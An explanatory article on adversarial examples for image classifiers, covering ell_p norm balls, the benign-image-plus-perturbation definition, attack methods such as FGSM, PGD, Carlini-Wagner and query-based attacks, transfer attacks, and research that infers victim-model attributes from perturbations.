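# The linear perturbation model of adversarial examples and the role of the radius epsilon in ell_p attacks

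## Images as vectors, classifiers, gradients and norms

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a machine learning model gets it wrong. The usual setting is image classification, where a model assigns a picture a label such as "panda" or "truck". Researchers describe the altered picture as an ordinary, or benign, image plus a perturbation, and they limit the size of the perturbation to a radius ε (epsilon).

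The best-known case is a photograph of a panda. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave the photograph to GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network from Google, and then added a faint pattern they had calculated from the network. The pattern changed each value in the image by about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record. GoogLeNet classified the original as a panda with 57.7% confidence and the altered copy as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. *Convolutional neural networks*, an overview for radiologists, reprints both images with these figures and notes that a human sees no change.

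Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, got a similar result with Inception v3, another image classifier, by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel. The wrong label can also be very different from the right one. In an example from MIT's *lecture 11*, a classifier labels a pig as an airliner after a little noise is added to the image.

Newer models have the same weakness. Balli, Stendardo and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization*, attacked a network that estimates how visible a faint object is in a CT scan. Perturbations of intermediate strength were invisible to the eye but caused misclassification in up to 75% of cases. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, write that neural networks are still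 nowhere near as robust as human vision after more than a decade of work on the problem.

### An image as a vector

A colour image holds three numbers for every pixel, one each for the intensity of red, green and blue. With eight bits per number, there are 2⁸ = 256 possible levels, from 0 (none of that colour) to 255 (full intensity). Listing all these numbers in a fixed order gives a vector with d = height × width × 3 entries. A 32×32 image has d = 3,072, and a 224×224 image has d = 150,528.

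Some image files have this layout. The binary version of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures, stores each image as 3,072 bytes. The first 1,024 are the red values, row by row from the top, followed by the green and blue values (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*).

Treating an image as a vector makes it a point in d-dimensional space. Raising one colour value of one pixel moves the point a short way along one axis. Changing the whole image moves it along many axes at once, and we can measure how far the point has moved and in which direction.

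Most papers divide every value by 255, so that entries lie between 0 and 1 and adjacent levels differ by 1/255, or about 0.0039. Every valid image then lies in the unit hypercube [0, 1]^d, the d-dimensional counterpart of a unit square. Carlini and Wagner report all their distances on this scale, where turning a greyscale pixel from white to black is a change of 1 rather than 255. Other papers keep the original levels, so readers need to know the scale to interpret a perturbation's size. A classifier also accepts values between two levels, such as 0.5 on the rescaled range, although an 8-bit file can store only the levels.

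Three datasets recur throughout the literature:

- MNIST is a set of handwritten digits, with 60,000 training and 10,000 test examples, which LeCun, Cortes and Burges host on *The MNIST Database*; the digits are grey and sit in frames of 28×28 pixels, as Idiap's *The MNIST Database of Handwritten Digits* records, so d = 784.
- CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour images of 32×32 pixels in ten classes, among them cats, ships and trucks, and its values run from 0 to 255, according to Keras' *CIFAR10 small images classification dataset*, a page of software documentation.
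- ImageNet is a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes, which researchers often resize to 224×224 pixels before a network processes them.

### The classifier and its loss

A classifier is a function that takes an image vector x and returns one score for each class. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) writes it as f_θ, a map from d real numbers to C real numbers, where C is the number of classes. For CIFAR-10, d is 3,072 and C is 10. The subscript θ (theta) stands for the parameters, the numbers inside the function that training sets. The predicted label is the class with the highest score.

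The raw scores, or logits, can be any real numbers. A final step, the softmax function, converts them into positive numbers that sum to 1 by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 become 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Researchers treat these outputs as probabilities, and the "confidence" in the panda case is one of them. It measures how far one logit exceeds the others, which need not match how often the model is right.

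The loss, J(θ, x, y), is the single number used in training to measure how badly the model does on an image x whose correct label is y. Classifiers most commonly use the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct class. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, and the loss grows without limit as the probability approaches 0. GoogLeNet's loss on the original panda image was −ln 0.577, or about 0.55. On the altered copy, it assigned a probability of 99.3% to "gibbon", which left at most 0.7% for "panda", so the loss was at least −ln 0.007, or about 4.96.

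An attacker wants to change the label, but the label stays constant as the image changes and then flips abruptly, so it does not show which small changes bring the flip nearer. The loss responds to every small change, so the attacker tries to raise the loss instead. This is a sensible approach, but *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) points out that raising the loss by a given amount does not guarantee a misclassification.

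### Two gradients of one loss

The gradient of a function is the list of its rates of change, one for each number the function depends on. J depends on both the parameters and the image, so it has a gradient for each. Training a model and attacking it differ largely in which gradient they use.

Training holds the images fixed, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters θ, and adjusts θ in the direction that lowers the loss. An attack instead holds θ fixed, computes the gradient with respect to the image x, and adjusts x in a direction that raises the loss. Wiyatno and colleagues describe this as "undoing training", although the attack doesn't change the model.

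A classifier with three inputs is small enough to show both gradients in full. Suppose that it chooses between two classes and gives the correct one the probability σ(w·x), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) and w·x is the sum of the inputs, each multiplied by its weight. This model is logistic regression, with the weights w in the role of θ. Let

w = (2, −1, 0.5) and x = (0.6, 0.2, 0.4).

Then w·x = 1.2 − 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.2, the probability of the correct class is about 0.77, and the cross-entropy loss is about 0.26. Differentiating the loss gives

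- with respect to the input: −(1 − 0.77) × w ≈ (−0.46, 0.23, −0.12)
- with respect to the weights: −(1 − 0.77) × x ≈ (−0.14, −0.05, −0.09)

The input gradient shows how the loss responds to small changes in each pixel. Raising the first value by 0.01 lowers the loss by about 0.0046, while raising the second by the same amount increases it by about 0.0023. An attacker who wants a higher loss would therefore darken the first and third pixels and brighten the second. The parameter gradient doesn't help with this choice, because it describes how the loss would change if the weights changed.

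The input gradient in this example is a multiple of the weights. In a deep network, the input passes through many layers, so the gradient can't be read directly from the weights. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for training networks, computes gradients by working backwards from the loss and applying the chain rule at each layer. Goodfellow and colleagues note that it also computes the input gradient efficiently. For a CIFAR-10 image, this gradient is a vector of 3,072 numbers, one for each colour value, so it can be displayed as a picture. It describes how the loss changes only very close to x, and its accuracy for larger changes depends on how sharply the loss curves there.

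### Measuring a perturbation with ell_p norms

A perturbation, written δ (delta), is the difference between the altered image and the benign one, and it is also a vector of d numbers. Saying that δ is "small" requires a rule for turning those d numbers into one. The usual rules are the ell_p norms. For a vector v and a number p of at least 1,

‖v‖_p = (|v₁|^p + |v₂|^p + … + |v_d|^p)^(1/p).

The absolute values remove the signs, so brightening a pixel counts as much as darkening it. Papers on adversarial examples use p = 1, p = 2 and p = ∞, along with a count of the changed entries, usually called ell_0. The table applies all four to the perturbation (3, −4, 0), which raises the first value by three levels, lowers the second by four and leaves the third unchanged.

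| Measure | Rule | Value for (3, −4, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| ell_0 | number of entries that are not zero | 2 |
| ell_1 | sum of the absolute values | 3 + 4 + 0 = 7 |
| ell_2 | square root of the sum of squares (ordinary straight-line distance) | √(9 + 16 + 0) = 5 |
| ell_∞ | largest absolute value | 4 |

The infinity norm is the limit of the ℓ_p norm as p grows. High powers magnify the entry with the largest absolute value far more than the rest, so the norm approaches that value. For (3, −4, 0), the norm is 4.02 at p = 10, close to the infinity norm of 4.

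The ell_0 count is not strictly a norm. Doubling a vector must double its norm, but (3, −4, 0) and (6, −8, 0) both have two non-zero entries. Papers also differ in what they count. Carlini and Wagner count pixels, and treat a pixel as changed if any of its three colour values differs. If (3, −4, 0) were the change to one pixel's red, green and blue values, their count would be 1, while a count of vector entries would be 2.

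The choice of p can change which of two perturbations is larger. Shifting all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by one level gives a perturbation with an ell_∞ norm of 1, while shifting a single value by 100 levels gives one with a norm of 100. The single-value shift is also larger under ell_2, at 100 against about 55. The uniform shift is larger under ell_1, at 3,072 against 100, and under ell_0, which counts the changed values, at 3,072 against 1. Lowering p therefore increases the size of a perturbation spread over many values relative to one concentrated on a few.

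### The norm ball

A norm and a radius ε define a region around the benign image x that contains every input whose distance from x is at most ε. Mathematicians call this region a ball, whatever its shape. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* defines the ell_∞ ball as the set of all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖_∞ ≤ ε. Replacing ∞ with another p gives the ball for that norm.

An image x with only two grey pixels is a point in two dimensions, so the norm balls centred on it can be drawn on paper.

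For an image with two pixels, the ell_∞ ball is a square with sides of length 2ε. Each pixel can change by up to ε in either direction, independently of the other, and at the corners both have changed by the full ε. Carlini and Wagner describe this constraint as a maximum budget for each pixel, with no limit on how many pixels change.

For an image with two pixels, the ell_2 ball is a disc of radius ε. One pixel can change by the full ε only if the other stays the same. If both change equally, each can change by at most about 0.71ε.

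For an image with two pixels, the ell_1 ball is a diamond with its four corners on the axes. The absolute changes to the two pixels can sum to at most ε, so if they are equal, each can be at most 0.5ε.

With an ell_0 limit of one changed pixel, the region is a cross made of a horizontal and a vertical line through x. The lines extend to the edge of the valid range because the limit applies to how many pixels change, not how much each one changes.

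For the same ε in two dimensions, the ell_1 diamond fits inside the ell_2 disc, which fits inside the ell_∞ square. Their areas are 2ε², about 3.14ε² and 4ε². The same ε therefore allows a different set of perturbations in each norm. For example, (3, −4, 0) lies inside the ell_∞ ball of radius 4.5 but outside the ell_1 and ell_2 balls of that radius. In d dimensions, the square becomes a hypercube, the disc a solid sphere and the diamond a shape with 2d corners. If any pixel value is less than ε from black (0) or white (1), part of the ball around the image falls outside [0, 1]^d, where points are not valid images.

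The ball defines exactly which changes to an image count as small. A classifier divides the space of images into regions, one or more for each label, and the border between two regions is a decision boundary. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, calls a point robust when the ball around it does not hit the boundary. Whether a point is robust can depend on the ball's shape as well as its size, so the text includes both the norm and the radius in the robustness specification. It claims only that the norms are mathematically explicit, since none of them perfectly models human perception. Carlini and Wagner expressed the same reservation ten years earlier and left finding a better distance measure to future work.

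## The definition: a benign image plus a computed perturbation

Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Can Adversarial Examples Be Parsed to Reveal Victim Model Information?*, define an adversarial example with two equations:

x′ = x + δ

δ = A(x, θ, ε)

In the linear perturbation model, an adversarial example is x′ = x + δ, where x is the benign image and δ is the perturbation. The attacker computes δ with an attack method A, which takes the image, the parameters θ of the victim model (the classifier under attack) and an attack strength ε. For ell_p attacks, ε is the radius of the norm ball around x.

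In this notation, each perturbation δ is specific to one image and one model. Yao and colleagues relied on this link when they trained a network to infer features of the victim model, such as its activation function, from δ.

Gong, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *Reverse Engineering of Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations*, had already used nearly the same notation, x′ = x + δ with δ = A(x, f, ε). Here f is the whole classifier instead of its parameters, and they write out the bound on δ, for example ‖δ‖_∞ ≤ ε. Five researchers worked on both papers, so the match reflects one group's habits. Other groups use different letters for the same idea.

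Gong and colleagues wanted to recover δ from x′ alone. The additive form makes this task well-posed, because subtracting an estimate of x from x′ gives an estimate of δ. The form also lets researchers apply only part of a perturbation. Gong and colleagues added δ to the benign image in steps of 20%, from 0% to the full amount.

### Earlier forms

The idea of attacking within a fixed distance predates the term "adversarial example". Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a paper first published in 2013, studied spam filters and malware detectors. Their classifier gives each sample x a score g(x), which is positive for malicious samples and negative for legitimate ones. Starting from a malicious sample x⁰, the attacker solves

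minimise g(x) subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max,

where d is a distance and d_max has the role that ε has today. The attacker takes small steps that lower g and returns to the edge of the allowed region whenever a step leaves it. The starting point here is malware or spam, so "benign" in later papers means unmodified and not harmless.

In their main experiment, the samples were PDF files, represented by counts of certain keywords. An attacker can easily add keywords to a PDF but can't easily remove them, so the experiment allowed only increases in the counts. Between 5 and 10 additions were almost always enough to get malware past a linear support vector machine, a simple classifier whose score is a weighted sum of its inputs. *Wild Patterns* (2017) describes how this formulation was extended from two classes to many.

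Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, introduced the term "adversarial example" and minimised the perturbation instead of bounding it. Writing r for the perturbation and l for the wrong label they wanted, they posed the problem

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]^m,

where m is the number of values in the image. This is hard to solve exactly, so they minimised c|r| + loss_f(x + r, l) within the same pixel range. The loss is low when the model assigns label l, and the constant c > 0 sets how heavily size counts against it. As Carlini and Wagner describe the method, a line search then looks for the c that gives the closest adversarial example. The method would be exact if the loss were convex (bowl-shaped, with no separate local minima). Neural networks don't have convex losses, so the result is an approximation.

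A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues returned to a bound. They wrote the altered input as x + η and required ‖η‖_∞ < ε, with ε small enough for the camera or file format to discard the difference. A classifier shouldn't treat two images differently if the recording equipment can't distinguish them. Their original argument for the bound therefore relied on the precision of the data and didn't require a theory of human vision.

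### Two senses of "linear"

The word "linear" in "linear perturbation model" means that the attacker adds δ to the image, value by value. It doesn't mean that x′ is a linear function of x, because δ depends on x, often in a complicated way.

Goodfellow and colleagues use "linear" for a claim about the victim. For a classifier that computes a weighted sum, the response to the altered image splits into two parts:

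w·(x + η) = w·x + w·η.

In a linear model, doubling the perturbation η doubles its effect on the score. "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" argues that deep networks behave linearly enough for the same reasoning to apply, and that this is the main reason adversarial examples exist. Experiments can test whether this claim holds for a particular network.

The equation x′ = x + δ holds for any victim model, whether or not a linear function approximates it well. For example, SquareAttack, one of the seven attacks that Yao and colleagues cover, uses random search. It computes no gradient and doesn't approximate the victim by a linear function, but its output is still an image plus a perturbation.

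### What the sum leaves open

Any two images of the same size differ by some δ. If x is a photograph of a panda and x′ is a photograph of a gibbon, then δ = x′ − x satisfies the first equation. But a classifier that labels x′ "gibbon" is correct, so x′ is not an adversarial example. A bound on the size of δ excludes this case only if it is tight enough. When pixel values run from 0 to 1, no value can change by more than 1, so the ell_∞ ball of radius 1 around any image contains every other image of the same size.

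The important parts of the definition are the limit on δ and the way A chooses it. Szegedy and colleagues showed how much the choice matters by attacking two small networks trained on MNIST digits. They measured distortion as the root-mean-square change per pixel on the 0-to-1 scale. Computed perturbations with average distortions of 0.058 and 0.065 reduced the networks' accuracy on the training images to 0%. Random Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, a larger distortion, caused no errors in either network. Even noise with a standard deviation of 1, which made the digits hardly readable, left about half of them correctly classified.

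### The conditions in published definitions

Researchers usually have four conditions in mind when they call x′ an adversarial example: the perturbation is small, x′ is a valid image, the model misclassifies x′, and the true label hasn't changed. Few published definitions include all four.

**The norm bound.** Zhang and Evans (2018), in *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples*, begin with the requirement that x′ look the same as a natural image. They consider this hard to define rigorously and substitute a bound on the ell_∞ norm. For an image x with label y, their set of adversarial examples is

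{x′ ∈ X : ‖x′ − x‖_∞ ≤ ε and the model's label for x′ is not y},

where X is the set of possible inputs. No attack method appears in this definition. Any point in the ball that the model gets wrong belongs to the set, whether or not anyone has found it.

A norm bound alone doesn't keep every pixel within the valid range. Szegedy and colleagues include the range [0, 1] as a constraint in their optimization problem. Tanay, Andrews and Griffin (2018), in *Built-in Vulnerabilities to Imperceptible Adversarial Perturbations*, clip the image back into the range after every step. Biggio and colleagues treat the range as optional, since keyword counts in a PDF need different limits. Yao and colleagues leave it out of their equations.

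An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives the label the attacker chose. Szegedy and colleagues use a targeted attack. In one of their figures, the network labels every altered image "ostrich", whatever the original showed.

The definition should also require the model to classify x correctly before the attack. Under the set definition above, an image that the model already misclassifies is an adversarial example of itself, with δ = 0. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) avoids this problem by computing the success rate of untargeted attacks only over images that the model originally classifies correctly.

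**The unchanged true label.** Formal definitions compare the model's output for x′ with y, the label of x, on the assumption that x′ still belongs to the same class. Szegedy and colleagues justify this by saying that imperceptibly small changes don't normally alter an object's class. The assumption can fail when changes are larger. Biggio and colleagues altered a handwritten 3 so that a classifier would label it a 7. One version of the attack added a term that favours images resembling real 7s, and the result looked like a mixture of the two digits. If an attack turned the 3 into a clear 7, the answer "7" would be correct, but the definitions would still count it as an error.

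The table shows how each work treats the four conditions.

| Work | Size of δ | Pixel range | Model's error | True label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biggio and colleagues | at most d_max | optional | the goal, but not a constraint | left to the choice of distance |
| Szegedy and colleagues | minimised | required | required, targeted | assumed unchanged |
| Goodfellow and colleagues | below ε in ell_∞ | not stated | required in the wording | unchanged if ε is below the data's precision |
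| Zhang and Evans | at most ε in ell_∞ | valid inputs only | required, untargeted | not a formal condition |
| Dong and colleagues | at most ε, or minimised | not stated | the goal, untargeted or targeted | not a formal condition |
| Gong and colleagues | at most ε | not stated | the goal | not a formal condition |
| Yao and colleagues | set by ε | not stated | the goal | not a formal condition |

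The column on the model's error shows whether a failed attack produces an adversarial example under each definition. Under the definitions of Szegedy and colleagues and of Zhang and Evans, a failed attack does not. Read literally, the equations of Yao and colleagues imply that it does, because A returns some δ for every image, and the sum of the image and δ is an adversarial example even if the victim still labels it correctly.

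Dong and colleagues use the term in this looser way. They call the output of an attack an adversarial example and then measure how often the classifier labels it correctly. Gong and colleagues' formula is equally loose, but they built their dataset only from successful attacks, keeping 3,000 images for each of 15 combinations of attack and victim model, or 45,000 in total.

Readers can't tell how often an attack works from a dataset that contains only its successes, because the dataset leaves out the failed attempts. Computing robust accuracy also requires those failures, since it is the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under attack.

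### A fixed radius or the smallest perturbation

Dong and colleagues set out the two problems that an attack can try to solve:

- constrained: maximise the loss J(θ, x′, y) over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖_p ≤ ε
- minimum-norm: minimise ‖x′ − x‖_p over all x′ that the model gets wrong

In the constrained problem, the attacker sets a maximum perturbation size and tests whether the model fails, while the minimum-norm problem is to find the smallest perturbation that makes the model fail.

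The three-input classifier from the previous section shows the difference. It has weights w = (2, −1, 0.5), and the image is x = (0.6, 0.2, 0.4). The score w·x is 1.2, and the label changes when it falls below 0. Under an ell_∞ bound, the attacker lowers the first and third values by ε and raises the second by ε. This reduces the score by 2ε + ε + 0.5ε = 3.5ε.

With ε = 0.2, the constrained attack lowers the score to 0.5. The loss rises from 0.26 to 0.47, but the label stays the same, so the attack fails. With ε = 0.4, the score is −0.2 and the attack succeeds. The minimum-norm attack directly finds the radius at which the score reaches zero, 1.2/3.5 ≈ 0.34.

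A single minimum-norm attack result therefore covers every radius. If the smallest perturbation that fools the model has norm 0.34, an attack can succeed at any larger radius but not at a smaller one. With a constrained attack, Dong and colleagues have to search over ε to find the same threshold.

Biggio and colleagues preferred to use the whole distance allowed. A sample that barely crosses the decision boundary is easy to stop, because the defender can move the threshold slightly. Pushing the score as far as the limit permits gives the attacker a margin of safety. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) also found that examples a model misclassifies with high confidence are more likely to fool a different model, although they need larger changes.

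The minimum-norm problem is more useful for measuring a model, because its answer is a distance that researchers can compare across models. Tanay and colleagues altered the first-layer weights of a network that classifies images of house numbers. Its accuracy on ordinary test images stayed at 92.0%, but the median ell_2 norm of the perturbations needed to fool it with high confidence fell from 1.5 to 0.067. Their attack stops at a set confidence level, so these aren't strictly minimum distances, but they still show a large loss of robustness that test accuracy doesn't reveal.

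For deep networks, attacks usually solve both problems only approximately. The perturbation found by a successful minimum-norm attack is therefore an upper bound on the size of the smallest one, and a constrained attack can fail even when the ball contains an adversarial example. Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, used formal verification to prove mathematically that no closer example exists. They proved that one defence, training on adversarial examples, had raised the required distortion by a factor of 4.2. A year later, Tanay and colleagues described such proofs as intractable for most models.

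### The Carlini-Wagner attack

The attack by Carlini and Wagner doesn't take a radius as an input, so it fits the notation A(x, θ, ε) only loosely. It minimises a sum of two terms, which in the ell_2 version is

‖δ‖₂² + c·h(x + δ).

The function h is a hinge loss. Yao and colleagues set the margin to zero in their experiments, so for an untargeted attack h is the amount by which the correct class's logit exceeds the highest other logit, or 0 if the correct class doesn't lead. Once h is 0, the attacker can reduce the sum only by making δ smaller. The weight c sets how much h counts relative to the size of δ.

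In the three-input example, h equals the score w·x′ when the score is positive. With c = 0.1, the sum is lowest at a perturbation of ell_2 norm 0.11, where the score is still 0.94 and the label doesn't change. With c = 1, the best perturbation reaches the decision boundary, at norm 0.52. With c = 10, the norm is still 0.52, because moving past the boundary would increase the norm without lowering h.

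Yao and colleagues run this attack on CIFAR-10 with c = 1 as the default. The size of δ varies by image, and they report an average ell_2 norm of around 0.33. If a perturbation of that norm were spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, each value would change by about 0.006, or 1.5 of the 255 levels. For their other ell_2 attacks, they set radii of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 in advance. They measured the 0.33 average after the attack, and the norm for a single image can be well above it.

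Dong and colleagues impose a radius on such attacks. They choose an ε, and if the perturbation is larger than ε, they discard it and return the original image. The attack then counts as a failure for that image at that radius.

Terms and notation also vary between papers. Yao and colleagues call ε the "attack strength", but Dong and colleagues use that term for the number of steps or queries an attack makes, and call ε the "perturbation budget". Tanay and colleagues use ε for the length of a single step.

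### Rotations, recolouring, patches and images without an original

Some altered images fool a classifier without changing what a person would say they show, but lie far outside any small norm ball around the original image. Zhang and Evans acknowledge that small geometric transformations can produce such examples.

A slight rotation is a simple example of a change that can have large ell_p norms. If a 28×28 image is black on the left half and white on the right, rotating it by 5 degrees about its centre moves the edge sideways by a little over one pixel at the top and bottom, so a few pixels switch completely between black and white. The ell_∞ norm of the change is therefore 1, the largest possible value. The ell_2 norm is about 3.6 if each pixel takes the average brightness of the area it covers. Changing every pixel by 8/255 would give an ell_∞ norm of only 0.03 and an ell_2 norm of 0.88.

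The rotated image still equals x + δ, where δ is the rotated image minus the original. The bound is what excludes it. An attacker could search for the angle that fools the model best, but the natural limit on that attack is a number of degrees. Szegedy and colleagues made a related point when they noted that views of one object from different angles can lie relatively far apart in pixel space. (Goodfellow and colleagues also mention "rotating x", but they mean turning the vector of pixel values in its high-dimensional space, which isn't the same as turning the picture.)

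Recolouring an image can keep it within the perturbation bound or take it outside. Brightening a whole image by 2/255 keeps it inside an ell_∞ ball of radius 8/255. Changing a red car to blue might turn a pixel from (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) into (0.1, 0.1, 0.8), which takes the image outside that ball because two values change by 0.7. Whether the true label changes depends on the task as well as on the two images. A vehicle classifier should give the same answer for the blue car, but the same change of colour would alter the correct label for a classifier that reads traffic lights.

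A visible patch is a small area, such as a printed sticker, that the attacker fills with a computed pattern. The patch replaces the pixels beneath it, so δ equals the pattern minus the original values inside the patch and 0 elsewhere. A 5×5 patch on a CIFAR-10 image changes at most 25 of 1,024 pixels, so its ell_0 count is small, but its ell_∞ norm can be as large as 1. An ell_0 bound of 25 pixels would allow the patch, but also 25 scattered dots that no sticker could reproduce. The attack meets the other conditions, but anyone can see the patch. The patch also has to leave enough of the object uncovered that the true label stays the same.

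An image with no benign original can't satisfy the definition. Suppose an attacker uses an image generator to create a new picture of a dog, and searches for one that a classifier labels "truck". There is no x, so δ and its norm are undefined. The attacker could choose another dog picture as x afterwards, but the choice would be arbitrary, because any picture of the same size fits the equation. There is also no x to take a label from, so a person has to look at the image and decide that it shows a dog.

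Many researchers would still call that picture an adversarial example. Tanay and colleagues describe how the term, which in 2013 referred to imperceptible changes to test images, came to mean any input that an attacker designs to make a model fail. The broader meaning covers all four cases and requires neither an original image nor a radius. Tanay and colleagues return to the narrower meaning in their own work.

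## What the perturbation takes from the image, the model and the attack strength

A takes the image x, the parameters θ and the radius ε as inputs, but attackers don't always have or want all three. Some look for one perturbation that works on many images, and some have no access to the victim's parameters. Investigators may instead have an adversarial example without knowing which model, method or radius produced it.

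### One perturbation for many images

A universal perturbation is a single δ that fools a model on many images. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues described such perturbations in 2017. *A Linearly Convergent GAN Inversion-based Algorithm for Reverse Engineering of Deceptions* (Thaker, Giampouras and Vidal, 2023) contrasts them with image-dependent perturbations, which the attacker computes separately for each image. A universal perturbation still depends on θ and ε, but not on the particular image being attacked.

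The three-input classifier with weights w = (2, −1, 0.5) shows why this can work. A perturbation δ adds w·δ to the score of any image x, so the successful attack from the previous section, δ = (−0.4, 0.4, −0.4), lowers every score by 1.4. It also changes the label of the image (0.5, 0.3, 0.4), whose score falls from 0.9 to −0.5. The image (0.9, 0.1, 0.4) keeps its label because its score only falls from 1.9 to 0.5. In this model, x affects whether the attack succeeds, but the best δ is the same for all images of the same class. For images of the other class, the attacker reverses the signs of δ.

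*SHERLOC* (Choi, Ma and Alfeld, 2026) uses the same cancellation for linear models with several outputs. If the attacker represents the victim as a matrix M, the change in its output is M(x + δ) − Mx = Mδ. Such models often have one fixed optimal attack.

A deep network's gradient differs from image to image, so a perturbation that works well on one image may do little to another. An attacker who wants a universal perturbation looks for a δ that raises the loss over a sample of images, but this δ will be less effective on some of those images than perturbations made for them individually. A universal patch has the same pattern on every image, but its δ also depends on the pixels it covers.

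### Attacks that use only the victim's outputs

Yao and colleagues sort their seven attacks by how much access to θ each one needs. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), projected gradient descent (PGD) and the Carlini-Wagner attack need full access. FGSM takes one step of size ε along the sign of the loss gradient, while PGD takes many smaller steps. AutoAttack combines gradient-based attacks with one that needs only the model's outputs. The other three, NES, ZO-signSGD and SquareAttack, submit images to the victim model and read its predictions.

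NES and ZO-signSGD use these predictions to estimate the gradient. The attacker shifts the image slightly, measures the change in loss and divides it by the size of the shift. In the three-input example, raising the first value by 0.01 lowers the loss from 0.26328 to 0.25869, which gives an estimate of −0.459. The exact rate of change is −0.463. ZO-signSGD uses the sign of this kind of estimate, called a forward difference. NES uses central differences, which compare the losses after equal shifts in opposite directions. Lowering the first value by 0.01 gives a loss of 0.26795, so the central estimate is (0.25869 − 0.26795)/0.02 = −0.463.

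A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so estimating a single gradient by shifting each value separately would take more than 3,000 queries. Attackers use fewer queries by shifting many values at once in random directions, but this makes the estimate noisier. Yao and colleagues allow 10 queries per estimate and up to 500 iterations, or up to about 5,000 queries per image. The method needs the victim model's probabilities, because a shift this small rarely changes the predicted label.

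SquareAttack's random search keeps the changes that raise the loss, and Yao and colleagues give it up to 5,000 queries as well.

The perturbation still depends on the victim model in all these attacks, although the attacker never sees θ. Gong and colleagues' notation, which uses the classifier f instead of θ, suits these attacks better because the attacker can query f.

### Perturbations computed on another model

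An attacker who can't query the victim model, or wants to avoid thousands of queries, can compute δ on a different model and hope that it also works on the victim. This is a transfer attack, and the model that supplies the gradients is the surrogate or source model. θ now belongs to the source model, not the victim.

Adversarial examples transfer better between models with similar architectures, according to earlier research that *DREAM* (2024) cites. This gives attackers a reason to find out what kind of model they face, and *DREAM* studies how to infer a hidden model's attributes from its outputs.

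Yao and colleagues measured transfer between 27 versions of ResNet9, a small convolutional network, using PGD perturbations with an ell_∞ radius of 8/255 on CIFAR-10. The versions differ in three attributes:

- the kernel size, which is the width in pixels of the window that a convolutional layer slides across the image (3, 5 or 7)
- the activation function, which is the non-linear function applied within the network (ReLU, tanh or ELU)
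- the weight sparsity, which is the share of weights set to zero (0%, 37.5% or 62.5%)

They then tested a defence in which the owner of the target model changes its attributes so that they differ from the source's. Robust accuracy was 0% with no change, 10.9% with only the sparsity changed, 31.2% with only the kernel size changed, 50.1% with only the activation function changed, and 66.3% with all three changed. Accuracy on ordinary images stayed between about 90% and 92% throughout. These figures cover only perturbations computed on the source model. An attacker who can compute gradients for the altered model, or query it, doesn't have to rely on transfer.

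### Inferring the victim model from the perturbation

If δ depends on θ, it may be possible to infer the victim model's attributes from δ, which Yao and colleagues call model parsing. They trained 135 victim models, one for every combination of five architectures (ResNet9, ResNet18, ResNet20, VGG11 and VGG13) with the three kernel sizes, three activation functions and three sparsity levels. They attacked each model with all seven methods, using images from the datasets' test sets. They then trained a second network, the parser, to predict the victim's attributes from the results of the attacks. The parser is a four-layer convolutional network with about 150,000 parameters and a separate output for each attribute.

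The parser was trained on 80% of the images and tested on the remaining 20%. The test images are therefore new, but the attack methods and victim models are the same as in training. Every image also appears with each victim model, so the parser can't infer the right answer from the image itself.

The main results on CIFAR-10 fix the architecture at ResNet9, which leaves 27 victims and three attributes, each with three possible values. Yao and colleagues report an average over the attributes, weighted by the number of values each can take. Random guessing would score 33.3% on each attribute and on this average. The table gives the average when the parser receives the adversarial example x′, an estimate of δ made from x′, or the true δ. The radius is 8/255 for ell_∞ attacks and 0.5 for ell_2 attacks other than Carlini-Wagner, which uses c = 1.

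| Attack | From x′ | From estimated δ | From true δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 78.80% | 94.15% | 96.89% |
| PGD, ell_∞ | 66.62% | 83.20% | 95.07% |
| PGD, ell_2 | 53.42% | 82.58% | 99.64% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 35.42% | 64.46% | 96.66% |
| AutoAttack, ell_∞ | 74.78% | 91.09% | 97.48% |
| AutoAttack, ell_2 | 56.26% | 86.89% | 99.95% |
| NES | 40.80% | 58.85% | 83.33% |
| ZO-signSGD | 42.48% | 61.20% | 84.87% |
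| SquareAttack, ell_∞ | 38.92% | 44.14% | 44.37% |
| SquareAttack, ell_2 | 36.21% | 42.30% | 44.05% |

The parser identifies the attributes almost perfectly from the true perturbations of gradient-based attacks, but does only about 11 percentage points better than chance on SquareAttack's. It reaches 83.33% on NES's perturbations, although NES has no more access to θ than SquareAttack does. This is probably because NES estimates the gradient, which depends on the victim's weights, while SquareAttack uses the victim only to decide which random changes to keep.

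Yao and colleagues also trained the parser on all five architectures together. Random guessing would then be right 20% of the time for the architecture and have a weighted average accuracy of 28.6%. Given the true δ from PGD at 8/255, the parser identified the architecture, activation function and kernel size each more than 95% of the time, but the sparsity only 79.99% of the time. It got all four right in 73.11% of cases, compared with 0.7% by chance.

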